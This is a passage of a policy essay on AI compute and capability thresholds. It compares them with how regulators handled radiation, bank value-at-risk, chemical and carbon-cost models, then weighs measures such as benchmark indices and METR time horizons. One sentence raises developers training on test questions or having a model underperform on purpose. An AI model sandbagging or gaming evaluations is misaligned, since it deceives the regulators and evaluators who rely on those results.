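People who say they "don't accept the theory" may think it is false or may be undecided. The difference hardly matters for sorting or for planning a workload, because both groups can use the same correlation and the same count of large models in the same way.

Belief in the theory begins to matter when a regulator fixes a threshold years ahead. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that compute will still pick out the right models in three years if the theory is true, and a 30 percent chance if it is false. A regulator that suspends judgement and gives the theory even odds should put the overall chance at 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 60 percent. One that rejects the theory, giving it only a 5 percent chance of being true, should put it at 33 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a regulator that rejects the theory needs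 either an independent reason to expect the correlation to last or a much shorter interval between reviews.

A government that has suspended judgement on whether more compute leads to more dangerous models can still argue for a cap on training. It can say that the theory may well be true, that the harm would be severe if it were, and that waiting for proof is too dangerous. A government that firmly denies the theory cannot make this argument. It might still cap training for some other purpose, such as saving electricity, but it could not honestly present the cap as a safety measure.

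A regulator's options also depend on which part of the theory it rejects. It can reject the geometrical explanation of scaling laws without losing any options. If it rejects the link between pretraining loss and capability, it can no longer use loss as a measure, but it can still use total compute. If it rejects even the weak form of claim 4, that serious harm requires some minimum capability, it would have no safety reason to select models by capability.

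A regulator that suspends judgement must still give reasons. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), which Jasanoff discusses, the US Supreme Court reviewed the Environmental Protection Agency's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases. It held that if the science was too uncertain for the agency to form a reasoned judgement, the agency had to say so. An AI regulator that is undecided about scaling would do well to say so too, and to tell developers which correlation it relies on and how long it expects that correlation to hold.

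## How other regulators have used disputed models

In 1991 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors and radioactive materials, rewrote its radiation rules using a model that assumes very low doses cause cancer, while admitting that nobody had firmly established whether they do. Regulators of banks, chemicals and greenhouse gases have also relied on models that many experts doubted. Some of those models have lasted much better than others, partly because of their quality, but also because of what regulators claimed for them, what evidence regulators asked for, and who could get the models replaced.

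### Radiation and the linear no-threshold model

The linear no-threshold model assumes that any dose of radiation raises the risk of cancer in proportion to its size. The main evidence comes from people who survived the atomic bombs of 1945. Their cancer risk rises in proportion to dose down to about 100 millisieverts (mSv, a unit that weights a dose by its biological effect). Below that, chance variation hides any extra cancers. Yet nearly all the exposures a nuclear regulator controls are below 100 mSv. The American limits are 50 mSv a year for workers and 1 mSv a year for the public.

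Regulators estimate the risk from low doses of radiation by drawing a straight line from the high-dose data down to zero. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose recommendations shape the rules in most countries, puts the slope at about 5 percent per sievert for fatal cancer. This figure is half the slope of the high-dose data, because experiments suggest that radiation does less damage per unit when the dose is small or delivered slowly. By this estimate, a dose of 10 mSv adds about 0.05 percentage points to a person's risk of dying from cancer.

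Researchers can hardly check that prediction. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's July 2026 proposed rule, *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, cites an estimate that 20 percent of Americans will die of solid cancers. That is about 2,000 deaths in a group of 10,000 people, and chance alone would typically move the total by about 40 in either direction. The model predicts five more deaths if everyone in the group receives 10 mSv. Researchers would need roughly 2.5 million people to detect that effect, even if they knew the normal death rate exactly.

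Radiation bodies have therefore defended the model as sensible policy. In 1991 the American agency called it appropriate "as a policy matter" in the absence of convincing evidence for a safe dose. The ICRP, in its 2007 recommendations, called it a "prudent basis" for protection and conceded that research is unlikely ever to verify it unambiguously. It also advised public health planners not to use the model to calculate deaths from very small doses across large populations, because the effects of such doses are too uncertain. For example, if a billion people each receive a millionth of a sievert, the model yields 50 deaths. This is partial acceptance in Dellsén's sense, since the ICRP relies on the model to set limits but not to estimate such deaths.

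The French academies of science and medicine argued in 2005 that radiation doses below a certain level do not cause cancer, according to *Disputes over the LNT Model*, a summary by Japan's Ministry of the Environment. The ICRP's reply is partly arithmetical. If there is a 50 percent chance that a given dose is below a safe threshold, the expected risk is half of what the linear no-threshold (LNT) model gives, which is equivalent to halving the slope of the model's line. Someone unsure about the model should therefore lower the risk estimate, but treating the risk as zero requires being almost certain that there is a threshold.

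Anyone can petition the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to replace the model but must meet a heavy burden of proof. Petitioners filed three petitions in 2015, arguing partly that low doses of radiation are good for people, an idea known as hormesis. The agency denied them in 2021, noting that no authoritative scientific advisory body supported hormesis as a basis for regulation.

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the agency to reconsider the model and to consider fixed limits instead. The American Institute of Physics reported that the order criticised the model as lacking a "sound scientific basis". He had some scientific support. Reason's *Needlessly Strict Federal Rules on Radiation Exposure Are Stalling Nuclear Power Development* (2025) describes a review in which researchers at Idaho National Laboratory concluded that studies had generally not shown statistically significant harm below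 100 mSv at low dose rates. But most studies of ordinary size would find nothing significant at those doses even if the linear model were exactly right.

The agency reconsidered the model and proposed to keep it. It found no "consensus-supported, regulation-ready alternative" and cited a 2020 analysis that concluded any safe threshold would be no higher than 10 mSv, a fifth of the annual limit for workers. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) argues that keeping the model makes the new rule more legally durable, because the agency reached the same conclusion about it in 2021 and little new evidence has appeared since.

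The agency proposes to abolish a duty that rests on the model. Licensees must currently keep exposures "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA, even when they are under the limit. Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) reports that the agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, compared this to telling drivers to obey the speed limit and also to drive as slowly as reasonably achievable. The agency says that licensees often reduced doses without any reasonable stopping point, and that they generally spent far more on each unit of dose avoided than the value it publishes for that purpose. It would replace ALARA with fixed dose levels at which specific precautions begin. The dose limits will not change, Fortune (2026) reports, although some workers could exceed an annual limit if they stay within a multi-year one. The rule could take effect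 in early 2027.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk*, objected that the NRC had confirmed the science and weakened the protections anyway. The objection has some force, because if risk continues below the limits, low-cost reductions there still prevent some cancers. But the model alone never implied ALARA, the requirement to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable. A licensee also needs to know how much a small reduction in risk is worth, and the NRC had published a figure without requiring anyone to treat it as a stopping point. The measurable gain from abolishing ALARA is also modest, since the NRC expects the whole proposal to save the industry about $9.5 million a year, plus benefits it could not quantify.

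### Value-at-risk in bank regulation

Bank supervisors can test value-at-risk (VaR) models every working day. VaR is the loss that a bank's trading portfolio should exceed only rarely. If a bank's one-day VaR at 99 percent is $10 million, it expects to lose more than $10 million on one trading day in a hundred. In 1996 the Basel Committee, which brings together bank supervisors from the main financial centres, let banks use their own VaR models to calculate the capital they had to hold against trading losses. They had to hold at least three times VaR, so a bank whose model understated its risk could hold less capital.

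The Basle Committee did not vouch for any bank's model, and it said that the industry had not settled on a method for testing one. Its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) told supervisors to compare each day's trading result with the value-at-risk (VaR) figure and count the "exceptions", the days when the loss was larger. Over 250 trading days, roughly a year, an accurate 99 percent model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average. If there are too many, the supervisor raises the multiplier applied to VaR in setting the bank's capital requirement.

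| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Capital multiplier | Chance that an accurate model produces at least this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | – |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 10.8% |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 4.1% |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.4% |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 0.4% |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 0.1% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 0.03% |

The increases are meant to bring a weak model up to the 99 percent standard. A model with five exceptions in 250 days appears to cover only 98 percent of them. If daily results follow a normal distribution, the 99th percentile is about 1.14 times the 98th, and raising the multiplier of 3 by the same proportion adds about 0.4.

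Five exceptions are weak evidence against a model, but supervisors who wait for stronger evidence will let bad models through. A model that really covers 98 percent of days has a 44 percent chance of staying in the green zone, and one that covers 97 percent has a 78 percent chance of staying out of the red zone. The Committee found no single cut-off that kept both kinds of error low, so it created a middle zone, where the increase applies unless the bank can show that its model is sound. In the red zone the increase is almost automatic, and the supervisor can consider forbidding the use of a model with severe problems.

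In 2007 the backtest detected serious trouble, but too late to prevent it. *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season*, an article in the trade publication Risk, reported 16 exceptions at the Swiss bank UBS in the third quarter, when an accurate model would be expected to produce fewer than one. They were the bank's first since 1998, and such a long gap was also suspicious. An accurate model has an 8 percent chance of a year without exceptions, and less than one chance in a hundred million of eight such years in a row. Either the model had long overstated UBS's everyday risk, or the bank's fee income had masked its trading losses, a distortion that the Committee had warned about. But supervisors penalised only models with too many exceptions, so a bank with none stayed in the green zone.

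UBS lost $19 billion on mortgage securities in 2007, according to the finance professor Philippe Jorion. Banks' value-at-risk (VaR) figures rose sharply in 2008, but exceptions (days when losses exceeded VaR) still soared, as Campbell reported in *The risk of value-at-risk*. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszeń, 2014) found that VaR at the large banks it studied was highly conservative before the crisis, but that exceptions were excessive and clustered during it. *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk* (O'Brien and Szerszeń, 2017) extended the study and found that VaR became too conservative again afterwards.

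The clustering undermined the test, because the Committee's probabilities assume that each day is independent. If markets suddenly become more volatile, a model fitted to calm months will fail day after day. Supervisors count the past year's exceptions every quarter, so they will raise the capital requirement after the bank has lost much of the money. The multiplier also depends on the number of exceptions, not their size, although the Committee told supervisors to worry more about very large ones. *Risk* later concluded, in *Exceptions to the rule*, that exceptions could not predict which banks would fail.

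Banks could have used better models. Tran and Tran, in *Value-at-risk and the global financial crisis*, examined seven large international banks and found that simple GARCH models, which forecast more volatility after volatile days, easily outperformed the banks' own. This finding weakens an argument in *The Art of the Unsolvable* (2007), where the legal scholar David Adelman held up financial modelling as an example for environmental regulators because Wall Street cares only about results and therefore weeds out methods that don't work. But methods that had caused no trouble for years failed that same year.

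Supervisors repaired the system but kept relying on models. They added a second VaR figure based on a period of market stress, and later decided to base capital on expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days. The Basel Committee's current rules still include the 1996 table of error probabilities. *Market knee-jerks keep VAR models on their toes* reports that exceptions rose again when markets became volatile between late 2021 and early 2023.

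### Default assumptions for toxic chemicals

Chemical regulators rarely see the outcomes they are trying to predict. They typically have to estimate what tiny doses do to people from tests in which rats received large doses. In *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), the US National Research Council identified almost fifty points in such an assessment where assessors must choose between answers. Adelman explains that at these points several answers are scientifically plausible and the evidence is not enough to show which is right. For example, assessors must decide whether a benign tumour in a rat counts as a warning, and how to convert a rat's dose into a human one. The Council advised agencies to write guidelines for these choices in advance. A default is an assumption that an agency uses unless it has good evidence for another.

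Suppose that 10 percent of rats develop tumours at a daily dose of 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. For cancer, regulators' usual default is to assume that risk falls in a straight line from there to zero, or by 1 percentage point for each milligram per kilogram. Ignoring adjustments for body size, someone who swallows a thousandth of a milligram per kilogram each day then has a risk of one in 100,000. But that person's risk is zero if the chemical is harmless until it overwhelms the body's ability to repair itself, and the rat test can't show which assumption is right.

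The Environmental Protection Agency uses a straight-line model of cancer risk at low doses as a default until somebody offers something better, without claiming that the model is true. People have long argued about how much better the alternative must be. In *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994), the National Research Council told the agency to keep its defaults, explain the reasons for each, and publish criteria for departing from them. The Council's committee could not agree on those criteria and printed two rival proposals as appendices. Under one, the agency would keep cautious defaults until the evidence against them was very strong. Under the other, it would use whatever assumption had the best scientific support.

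The agency moved toward the second view in its 2005 cancer guidelines, under which assessors should start from all the available evidence and use a default only where that evidence is insufficient. In *Science and Decisions* (2009), the Council proposed a firmer test, that the agency replace a default only when the alternative is "clearly superior", meaning clearly more plausible than the default.

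The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has sometimes set aside a default assumption when there was good evidence against it. Some chemicals cause kidney tumours in male rats through a protein that people do not produce, and in 1991 the EPA told assessors to disregard those tumours when estimating human risk. Other cases went badly. The EPA began reassessing formaldehyde in the late 1990s and finished in 2024, after disputes that were partly about whether to use a detailed biological model instead of the default assumption that risk rises in a straight line with dose. With chloroform, the EPA accepted evidence of a threshold dose below which the chemical poses no cancer risk but kept the straight-line default, and a federal court struck down the result.

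*Science and Decisions* also warned about unwritten defaults. For example, agencies tend to treat untested chemicals as though they posed no risk. A compute threshold can have the same effect, because officials may treat models below it as safe without having examined them.

### The social cost of carbon

The social cost of carbon is an estimate, in dollars, of the harm done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. American agencies have used it to weigh the costs and benefits of new rules. For example, if an efficiency standard for refrigerators prevents a million tonnes of emissions and each tonne does $50 of harm, the agency can count $50 million as a benefit.

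Economists calculate the social cost of carbon with integrated assessment models. These models convert emissions into warming, warming into lost economic output, and future losses into today's money. Economists run a model with and without extra emissions, and the difference in losses gives the cost per tonne. In 2010, a US federal working group averaged the results of three models, DICE, PAGE and FUND, and published a central estimate of $21 per tonne. The group acknowledged that the models left out many kinds of damage, gave a range of values and promised updates. But it could not check the estimate against outcomes, because the models run to 2300.

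Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, argued in *Climate Change Policy* (2013) that these models tell us "very little". He objected that modellers can choose the discount rate, which converts future losses into today's money, and that this choice has an enormous effect on the results. At a rate of 2 percent, $1,000 of damage 100 years from now is worth $138 today. At 3 percent it is worth $52, and at 7 percent about $1.

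Pindyck also argued that the formulas for damage have no real basis in theory or data. In one version of DICE, warming of T degrees reduces output by roughly 0.28 × T² percent, which is 2.5 percent at 3 degrees and about 10 percent at 6 degrees. No modern economy has experienced 6 degrees of warming, so the second figure depends heavily on the choice to square T rather than cube it. The models also could not estimate the chance of a catastrophe, which Pindyck thought mattered most.

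The best reply is that agencies still need a number. An agency that leaves carbon out of its calculations in effect values the harm at zero, which is harder to defend than a rough estimate. Pindyck himself thought governments should put a price on emissions and was willing to start with the working group's figure. He mainly objected to the impression of precision. He later asked experts how likely they thought extreme economic losses were, and the answers of the most confident, with outliers removed, implied a cost of $80 to $100 a tonne.

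Agencies used the working group's estimates in dozens of rules, but they were easy to change. President Trump disbanded the group in 2017. Agencies then counted only damage within the United States, at discount rates of 3 and 7 percent, which gave about $1 to $7 a tonne. The Biden administration restored a figure of $51 in 2021, and in 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency raised it to $190, using newer research on damages and a discount rate of 2 percent. Trump disbanded the revived group in January 2025, and that May the White House told agencies to stop putting a dollar value on greenhouse gas emissions unless the law plainly required it. The 2023 increase drew on a good deal of new science, but the changes in 2017 and 2025 followed elections.

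### Why some uses lasted

Trump attacked both the radiation model and the social cost of carbon by executive order. Only the radiation model has survived so far, partly because the radiation limits depend much less on the disputed part of the model. Scientists disagree about the effects of doses near zero, but the worker limit is five times higher than the highest threshold the agency thought the evidence allowed. For the social cost of carbon, reasonable-sounding choices about discounting and foreign damage moved the estimate from $1 to $190, enough to change whether a rule appeared justified.

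Regulators can check for this weakness before adopting a model by running it with rival assumptions and seeing whether their decision changes. In *Models*, a teaching module for future policymakers, Fisher, Pascual and Wagner (2016) ask whether modellers should have to do this for every significant assumption, and when they should stop. They could sensibly stop when the remaining alternatives no longer affect the decision.

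The radiation model was also better protected than the carbon estimates. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could cite international advisory bodies and its own published reasons for rejecting the petitions in 2021, while the carbon estimates came from a working group that any president could dissolve. Rules about evidence help too, because a bank in the yellow zone, or a chemical company facing a "clearly superior" standard, knows roughly what it has to prove. These rules don't stop a determined government from changing a model, but they make it easier to see when it has done so without new evidence.

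VaR had clear rules and far more data than the other models, but it still failed in a crisis. Supervisors tested it on ordinary days but relied on it to keep banks solvent under extreme conditions. In Parker's terms, the models may have been adequate for managing a trading desk in normal conditions but not for setting capital before a crisis. Supervisors would have learned little about a panic from another calm year of data.

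Regulators also did better when they used a model for limited purposes. The ICRP uses the linear model to set limits but not to predict deaths, and ALARA, which had no clear end point, was the hardest duty to defend. A compute threshold that triggers a specific review is more like a dose limit, while a duty to keep training compute as low as reasonably possible would be more like ALARA and would probably cause similar arguments.

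A model's survival is not evidence that it is accurate. The linear model has lasted partly because no feasible study could refute it at low doses. VaR has a worse reputation partly because supervisors tested it every day and could see it fail. A regulator concerned only with avoiding embarrassment would therefore choose a model that nobody could test.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Banks get about 250 results a year, and radiation scientists have followed survivors of the 1945 atomic bombings for decades, but an AI regulator has no comparable record of catastrophes caused by AI, the harm it most wants to prevent. Harmless models add evidence slowly. If something has not happened in n independent trials, a statistician can say with 95 percent confidence only that its probability in each trial is below about 3/n. Even if none of the 33 models that Epoch AI counted at or above the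 European threshold ever causes a catastrophe, a regulator could conclude only that the risk per model is below about 9 percent. Showing that it is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 harmless models, and the next model would have to be similar to them.

New AI models differ from old ones, and a FLOP produces more capability each year as algorithms improve. Old radiation data remain useful because a sievert does the same damage to a cell today as it did in 1945. Developers can also change how they train models to stay below a threshold, much as banks could choose models that reduced the capital they had to hold. In both respects AI is closer to banking than to radiation, so an AI regulator should expect old evidence to lose its value fairly quickly.

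Chemical regulation is the closest comparison for most purposes. Regulators can't wait for a catastrophe, but they can test AI models for dangerous abilities, as toxicologists test chemicals on rats. They can then check whether compute predicts which models do well on those tests, and could have a track record within a year or two. They still wouldn't know how often a model that can help design a weapon in a test leads to an actual attack. For that, they need a default assumption, a published reason for it, and a standard of evidence for replacing it.

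The comparison is less helpful for a government that wants to cap training, because its case depends on the chance of a catastrophe, and Pindyck thought climate models were no help in estimating that kind of risk. Smaller incidents, such as the one involving Hugging Face, can show how safeguards fail, but nobody knows how to use them to calculate the chance of a catastrophe.

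## Choosing what to measure

Before setting a threshold, a regulator has to decide what to measure. Lawmakers and researchers have proposed six main candidates: training compute, a capability index, time horizon, tests for specific dangerous abilities, the number of users, and the developer's revenue or spending. A regulator would like a measure that is closely connected with danger and available before a model's release, but the measures most closely connected with danger become available last.

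### Training compute

The European Commission illustrates both ways of estimating compute on real but unnamed models. Model A has 3.8 billion parameters, and its developer trained it on 3.3 trillion tokens, so the design formula gives

C ≈ 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

The Commission estimated the compute for Model B, an image generator, from its running time of 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s, or 7.2 × 10^8 chip-seconds. It assumed that the chips ran at half of a peak speed of 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second, which gives about 10^23 FLOP.

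The estimate depends heavily on the assumed speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) reports that chips training a language model typically achieve between 20 and 60 percent of their peak speed. If the same range applied to Model B, its total could be anywhere from 4.3 × 10^22 to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, which could put it above or below the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models. An outsider has to guess the true figure, which the developer can look up.

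The design formula also has a smaller error, because it ignores some of the work that grows with the length of the text a model reads at once. For Llama 3.1 405B, a detailed count gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6 percent more than the formula's 3.8 × 10^25. The two estimation methods often differ by more than that. Erben and colleagues compared them on 23 models whose developers had published enough information to use both, and found that the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. A developer could therefore get 8 × 10^24 FLOP from one method, below the European threshold, and 11.2 × 10^24 from the other, above it. Erben and colleagues propose requiring developers to report both figures and use their geometric mean (the square root of their product), here about 9.5 × 10^24. The Commission lets developers choose their method, so a developer near the threshold has a reason to choose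 the one that gives the lower figure.

The choice of which compute to count can change the total much more. The European Commission counts the compute behind any existing model that a developer builds into a new one. It excludes the compute behind synthetic data that anyone can download and behind auxiliary models, such as the reward models that grade a model's answers during reinforcement learning. A developer might combine ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network. The Commission's rule, read literally, would give a total of 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest of the ten, or 10^25 FLOP, because combining models mostly pools abilities they already have. They admit that developers could use this rule to hide compute. They would also leave out reusable synthetic data,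 although a recital of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation as part of training.

Compute's great advantage is that developers can estimate it before training starts. They typically commit chips to a training run between a few days and two weeks beforehand, and Erben and colleagues argue that by then developers know the total well enough to notify the Commission. A regulator can check the reported total by comparing the two estimates with each other and with the electricity used, or by asking the cloud company that rented out the chips. Checking with the cloud company is less reliable because about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe and some developers are part of the same company as their cloud provider.

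### A capability score from many benchmarks

The EU AI Act uses its compute threshold only as a proxy for capability, and it also lets the Commission judge capability directly, with benchmarks and other tools. To help work out how, the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, convened a group of outside experts between September 2024 and June 2025. They produced six studies, on subjects including compute, capability, safety benchmarks and market reach.

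Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, wrote the one on capability. They use principal components analysis, a standard technique for summarising many related measurements in a few numbers, and it works as follows:

1. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Their example has 33 models and four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), GPQA-diamond (difficult science questions), the hardest level of MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming problems).
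2. Standardise each column by subtracting its average and dividing by its spread, so that a benchmark doesn't count for more just because its scores vary more.
3. Find the weighted combination of columns on which the models differ most. Statisticians call this the first principal component, and Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret it as general capability. The four benchmarks ended up with nearly equal weights, and the component accounted for 69 percent of the variation in the table.
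4. Convert the weights back to ordinary benchmark scores, written as fractions between 0 and 1:

   score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

5. Pick a reference model and use its score as the cut-off. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose results of 0.735, 0.439, 0.476 and 0.902 give a score of 0.99 (or 0.98 with the rounded weights above).

To save money, developers would run the cheap benchmarks first. A model that scored below 65 percent on MMLU-Pro, for example, would need no further testing.

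Hobbhahn and colleagues present the example as a proof of concept with "many known failures", and the failures are quite serious. DeepSeek-R1, one of the most capable open models of its time, came 31st out of 33 because it kept running out of tokens before answering. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, is listed with a slightly better result in hard mathematics than OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model. That is hardly credible, and some entries in the table are estimates that fill gaps in the data. Hobbhahn and colleagues also call the choice of GPT-4o arbitrary and suggest that by July 2025 o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic.

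The ranking mostly didn't depend on any one benchmark. Removing MMLU-Pro gave a ranking that had a correlation of 0.91 with the original, so 23 of the 528 possible pairs of models swapped places. But a regulator applying a threshold cares about the models closest to it, and a stable overall ranking doesn't help much with those. Mistral Large scored 0.94, just below GPT-4o. It would have passed with 1.6 percentage points more on GPQA-diamond, or about three more correct answers out of 198.

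Their table also shows that a regulator selecting models by compute can miss a more capable model while examining a less capable one. Llama 3.1 405B used nearly four times the European compute threshold but scored only 0.52, which would fall below the cut-off. DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.83. Its developer reports that it uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the design formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold.

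Epoch AI's capability index deals better with missing results. It relies on item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who had taken different tests, as *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of online notes, explains. In a common version of the theory,

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, and a how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should get half of it right. Statisticians estimate all the capabilities and difficulties together, so a model needs results on only some of the benchmarks. The error is still considerable. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. That is nearly seven points wide, and seven points separated Claude 3.6 Sonnet from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the comparison Kaplan published.

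Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that no capability index has a true scale. Each point on an index need not represent the same gain in capability, the way each degree Celsius represents the same rise in temperature. This is a serious problem for claims that progress is accelerating. It matters less for a threshold, because a regulator only needs to know whether a model is above or below the line, so the index only has to rank models correctly.

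Public benchmark scores are easy to check because anyone with access to a model can rerun the tests. They're also easy to manipulate, since a developer can train a model on the questions or make it do badly on purpose. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect companies not to make their models do badly because poor results would put off customers. That seems right for a model on sale, but a company doesn't have that worry about a model it keeps for its own use.

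### Time horizon and its ceiling

A time horizon is easier to picture than an index score. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation calculates one. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

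chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If h is 8 hours and b is 1, the model should complete 80 percent of two-hour tasks and 20 percent of 32-hour tasks.

To estimate h well, METR needs many tasks that the model completes about half the time, but it has very few for the best models of 2026. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) counts about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR*, a post on LessWrong, notes that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 94 percent of tasks of 16 minutes to about an hour. Its results on the 82 tasks under four minutes therefore add almost no information about h. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that METR's confidence interval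 for this model ran from 5 to 66 hours, and quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy".

METR had already enlarged its task set once, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the new set as "nearly saturated". In May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The choice of curve adds further error. For recent models, METR found that reasonable alternatives lowered the time horizon by up to 35 percent and raised the length of task a model completes 80 percent of the time by up to 100 percent.

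A regulator could still use a low threshold. Claude Opus 4.6 is clearly above two hours, but its interval of 5 to 66 hours is too wide to tell whether it is above 24. A threshold meant to pick out the most advanced models would have to be in the range where the measurement is too imprecise. METR can extend the range by writing longer tasks, but having three people attempt a 40-hour task takes up to 120 hours of skilled work.

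A METR evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and METR doesn't promise to cover every model. Keeping about 85 percent of the tasks private makes it harder for developers to train on them, but it also means outsiders can't easily repeat METR's work. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a time horizon is better evidence about hacking than about biology.

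### Tests for dangerous abilities

A regulator worried about biological weapons can test directly whether an AI model helps people use them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test that compares the success rates of novices with and without an AI model as they work through a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack. Some companies have specified in advance which abilities would pose an intolerable risk without enough safeguards.

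Such tests need a lot of people. Suppose 5 of 50 novices succeed without the model, and 10 of another 50 succeed with it. The success rate doubles from 10 to 20 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +24 percentage points, so the model might help a great deal or not at all. A poor result may also mean only that the testers didn't know how to use the model well.

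On the other hand, these tests don't depend on most of the disputed theory, because they measure an ability regardless of how the model acquired it or how much compute that took. The regulator still has to assume that success in a simulation carries over to the real world, which is a specific form of claim 4. The regulator also needs a finished model, access to it, and people who understand weapons well enough to judge the answers.

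### Users, revenue and spending

The EU AI Act also accounts for harm that comes from a model's wide use. *Recital 111* treats significant market reach as a separate ground for systemic risk, and *Annex XIII* presumes a high impact once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the Union. A fault in a model that millions of people rely on can do a lot of damage even if the model isn't especially capable.

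Developers can count registered accounts quite accurately, though one person may have several. Nobody can count the people who download a model and run it on their own computers. User numbers are also available only after release, and they're a poor guide to the risk that someone will use a model to make a weapon, since a single user may be enough.

Revenue is the easiest measure to verify, because companies already keep audited accounts. The $500 million revenue threshold in California and New York requires no theory of AI if its purpose is to spare small companies the cost of compliance. If legislators meant it to identify dangerous developers, they would have to assume that dangerous models come from companies with large sales. A well-funded laboratory with no product to sell would be an exception.

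Spending on training is closer to compute. At the speed the Commission assumed in one of its examples, an Nvidia H100 chip running at half its peak performs about 1.8 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a run of 10^26 operations takes about 56 million chip-hours. That costs $112 million at $2 an hour and $169 million at $3. A spending threshold therefore has the weaknesses of a compute threshold, and the price of chips adds another source of error.

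### Whether compute works as a first filter

Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Better data and training methods let small models outperform large ones, and researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Hooker also complains that no policy had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over any other number, and that thresholds so high fail to address the harm existing models do.

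One of Hooker's examples is Falcon 180B, which the much smaller Llama 3 8B easily outperforms. Hooker compares their parameters, though, and the laws' thresholds are set in compute. From the developers' published figures of 3.5 trillion and 15 trillion training tokens, the design formula gives about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Falcon and 7 × 10^23 for Llama. Falcon had 22 times as many parameters but used only about five times as much compute. Hooker's point still holds, since the model trained with less compute performed better, but both models are well below every threshold in the laws. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B are a better example, because only the weaker of the two exceeds the European threshold.

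Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, accept much of this. They call compute "only a crude proxy" for capability, and a cruder one for risk. But they want regulators to use it only as an initial filter, to identify models that deserve notification and testing. The results of the tests would then determine which safeguards a developer must adopt. They answer Hooker directly, writing that the essay lacks nuance about what thresholds are for. A filter can include some harmless models as long as somebody examines them afterwards. (Heim is also one of the researchers behind the Joint Research Centre's study of compute.)

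This is a better answer to the complaint that harmless models fall above the line than to the complaint that dangerous ones fall below it. Nobody examines the models that a filter leaves out, so a later test can't catch a dangerous one among them. Heim and Koessler respond that risk estimates and capability tests are better guides to danger but come too late or are too hard to carry out for every model. The disagreement is therefore partly about how often dangerous models fall below the threshold, which is a factual question, and partly about how much accuracy a regulator should give up to know early.

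Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one that adjusts automatically to cover a set percentage of each year's models, ranked on an index of several measures. If developers released 200 models in a year, a rule covering the top 5 percent would select ten. A regulator could apply the rule without deciding how much compute is dangerous, and could plan its workload. But a developer couldn't be sure in January whether its model would be in the top ten, because that would depend on what its competitors released by December. The rule would also select ten models even if all were harmless.

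The European and American laws were right to count all training compute. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute, partly because later training usually added about 1 percent to the total and at most about 14 percent, but this advice is now outdated. They also noted that improvements after pretraining could raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute would. A model pretrained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP might then perform like one trained with between 4.5 × 10^25 and 1.8 × 10^26. In 2025, Erben and colleagues cited DeepSeek-R1, which used about 20 percent of its compute after pretraining, and Kaplan's comparison shows how much such later training can now add.

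### Combining measures

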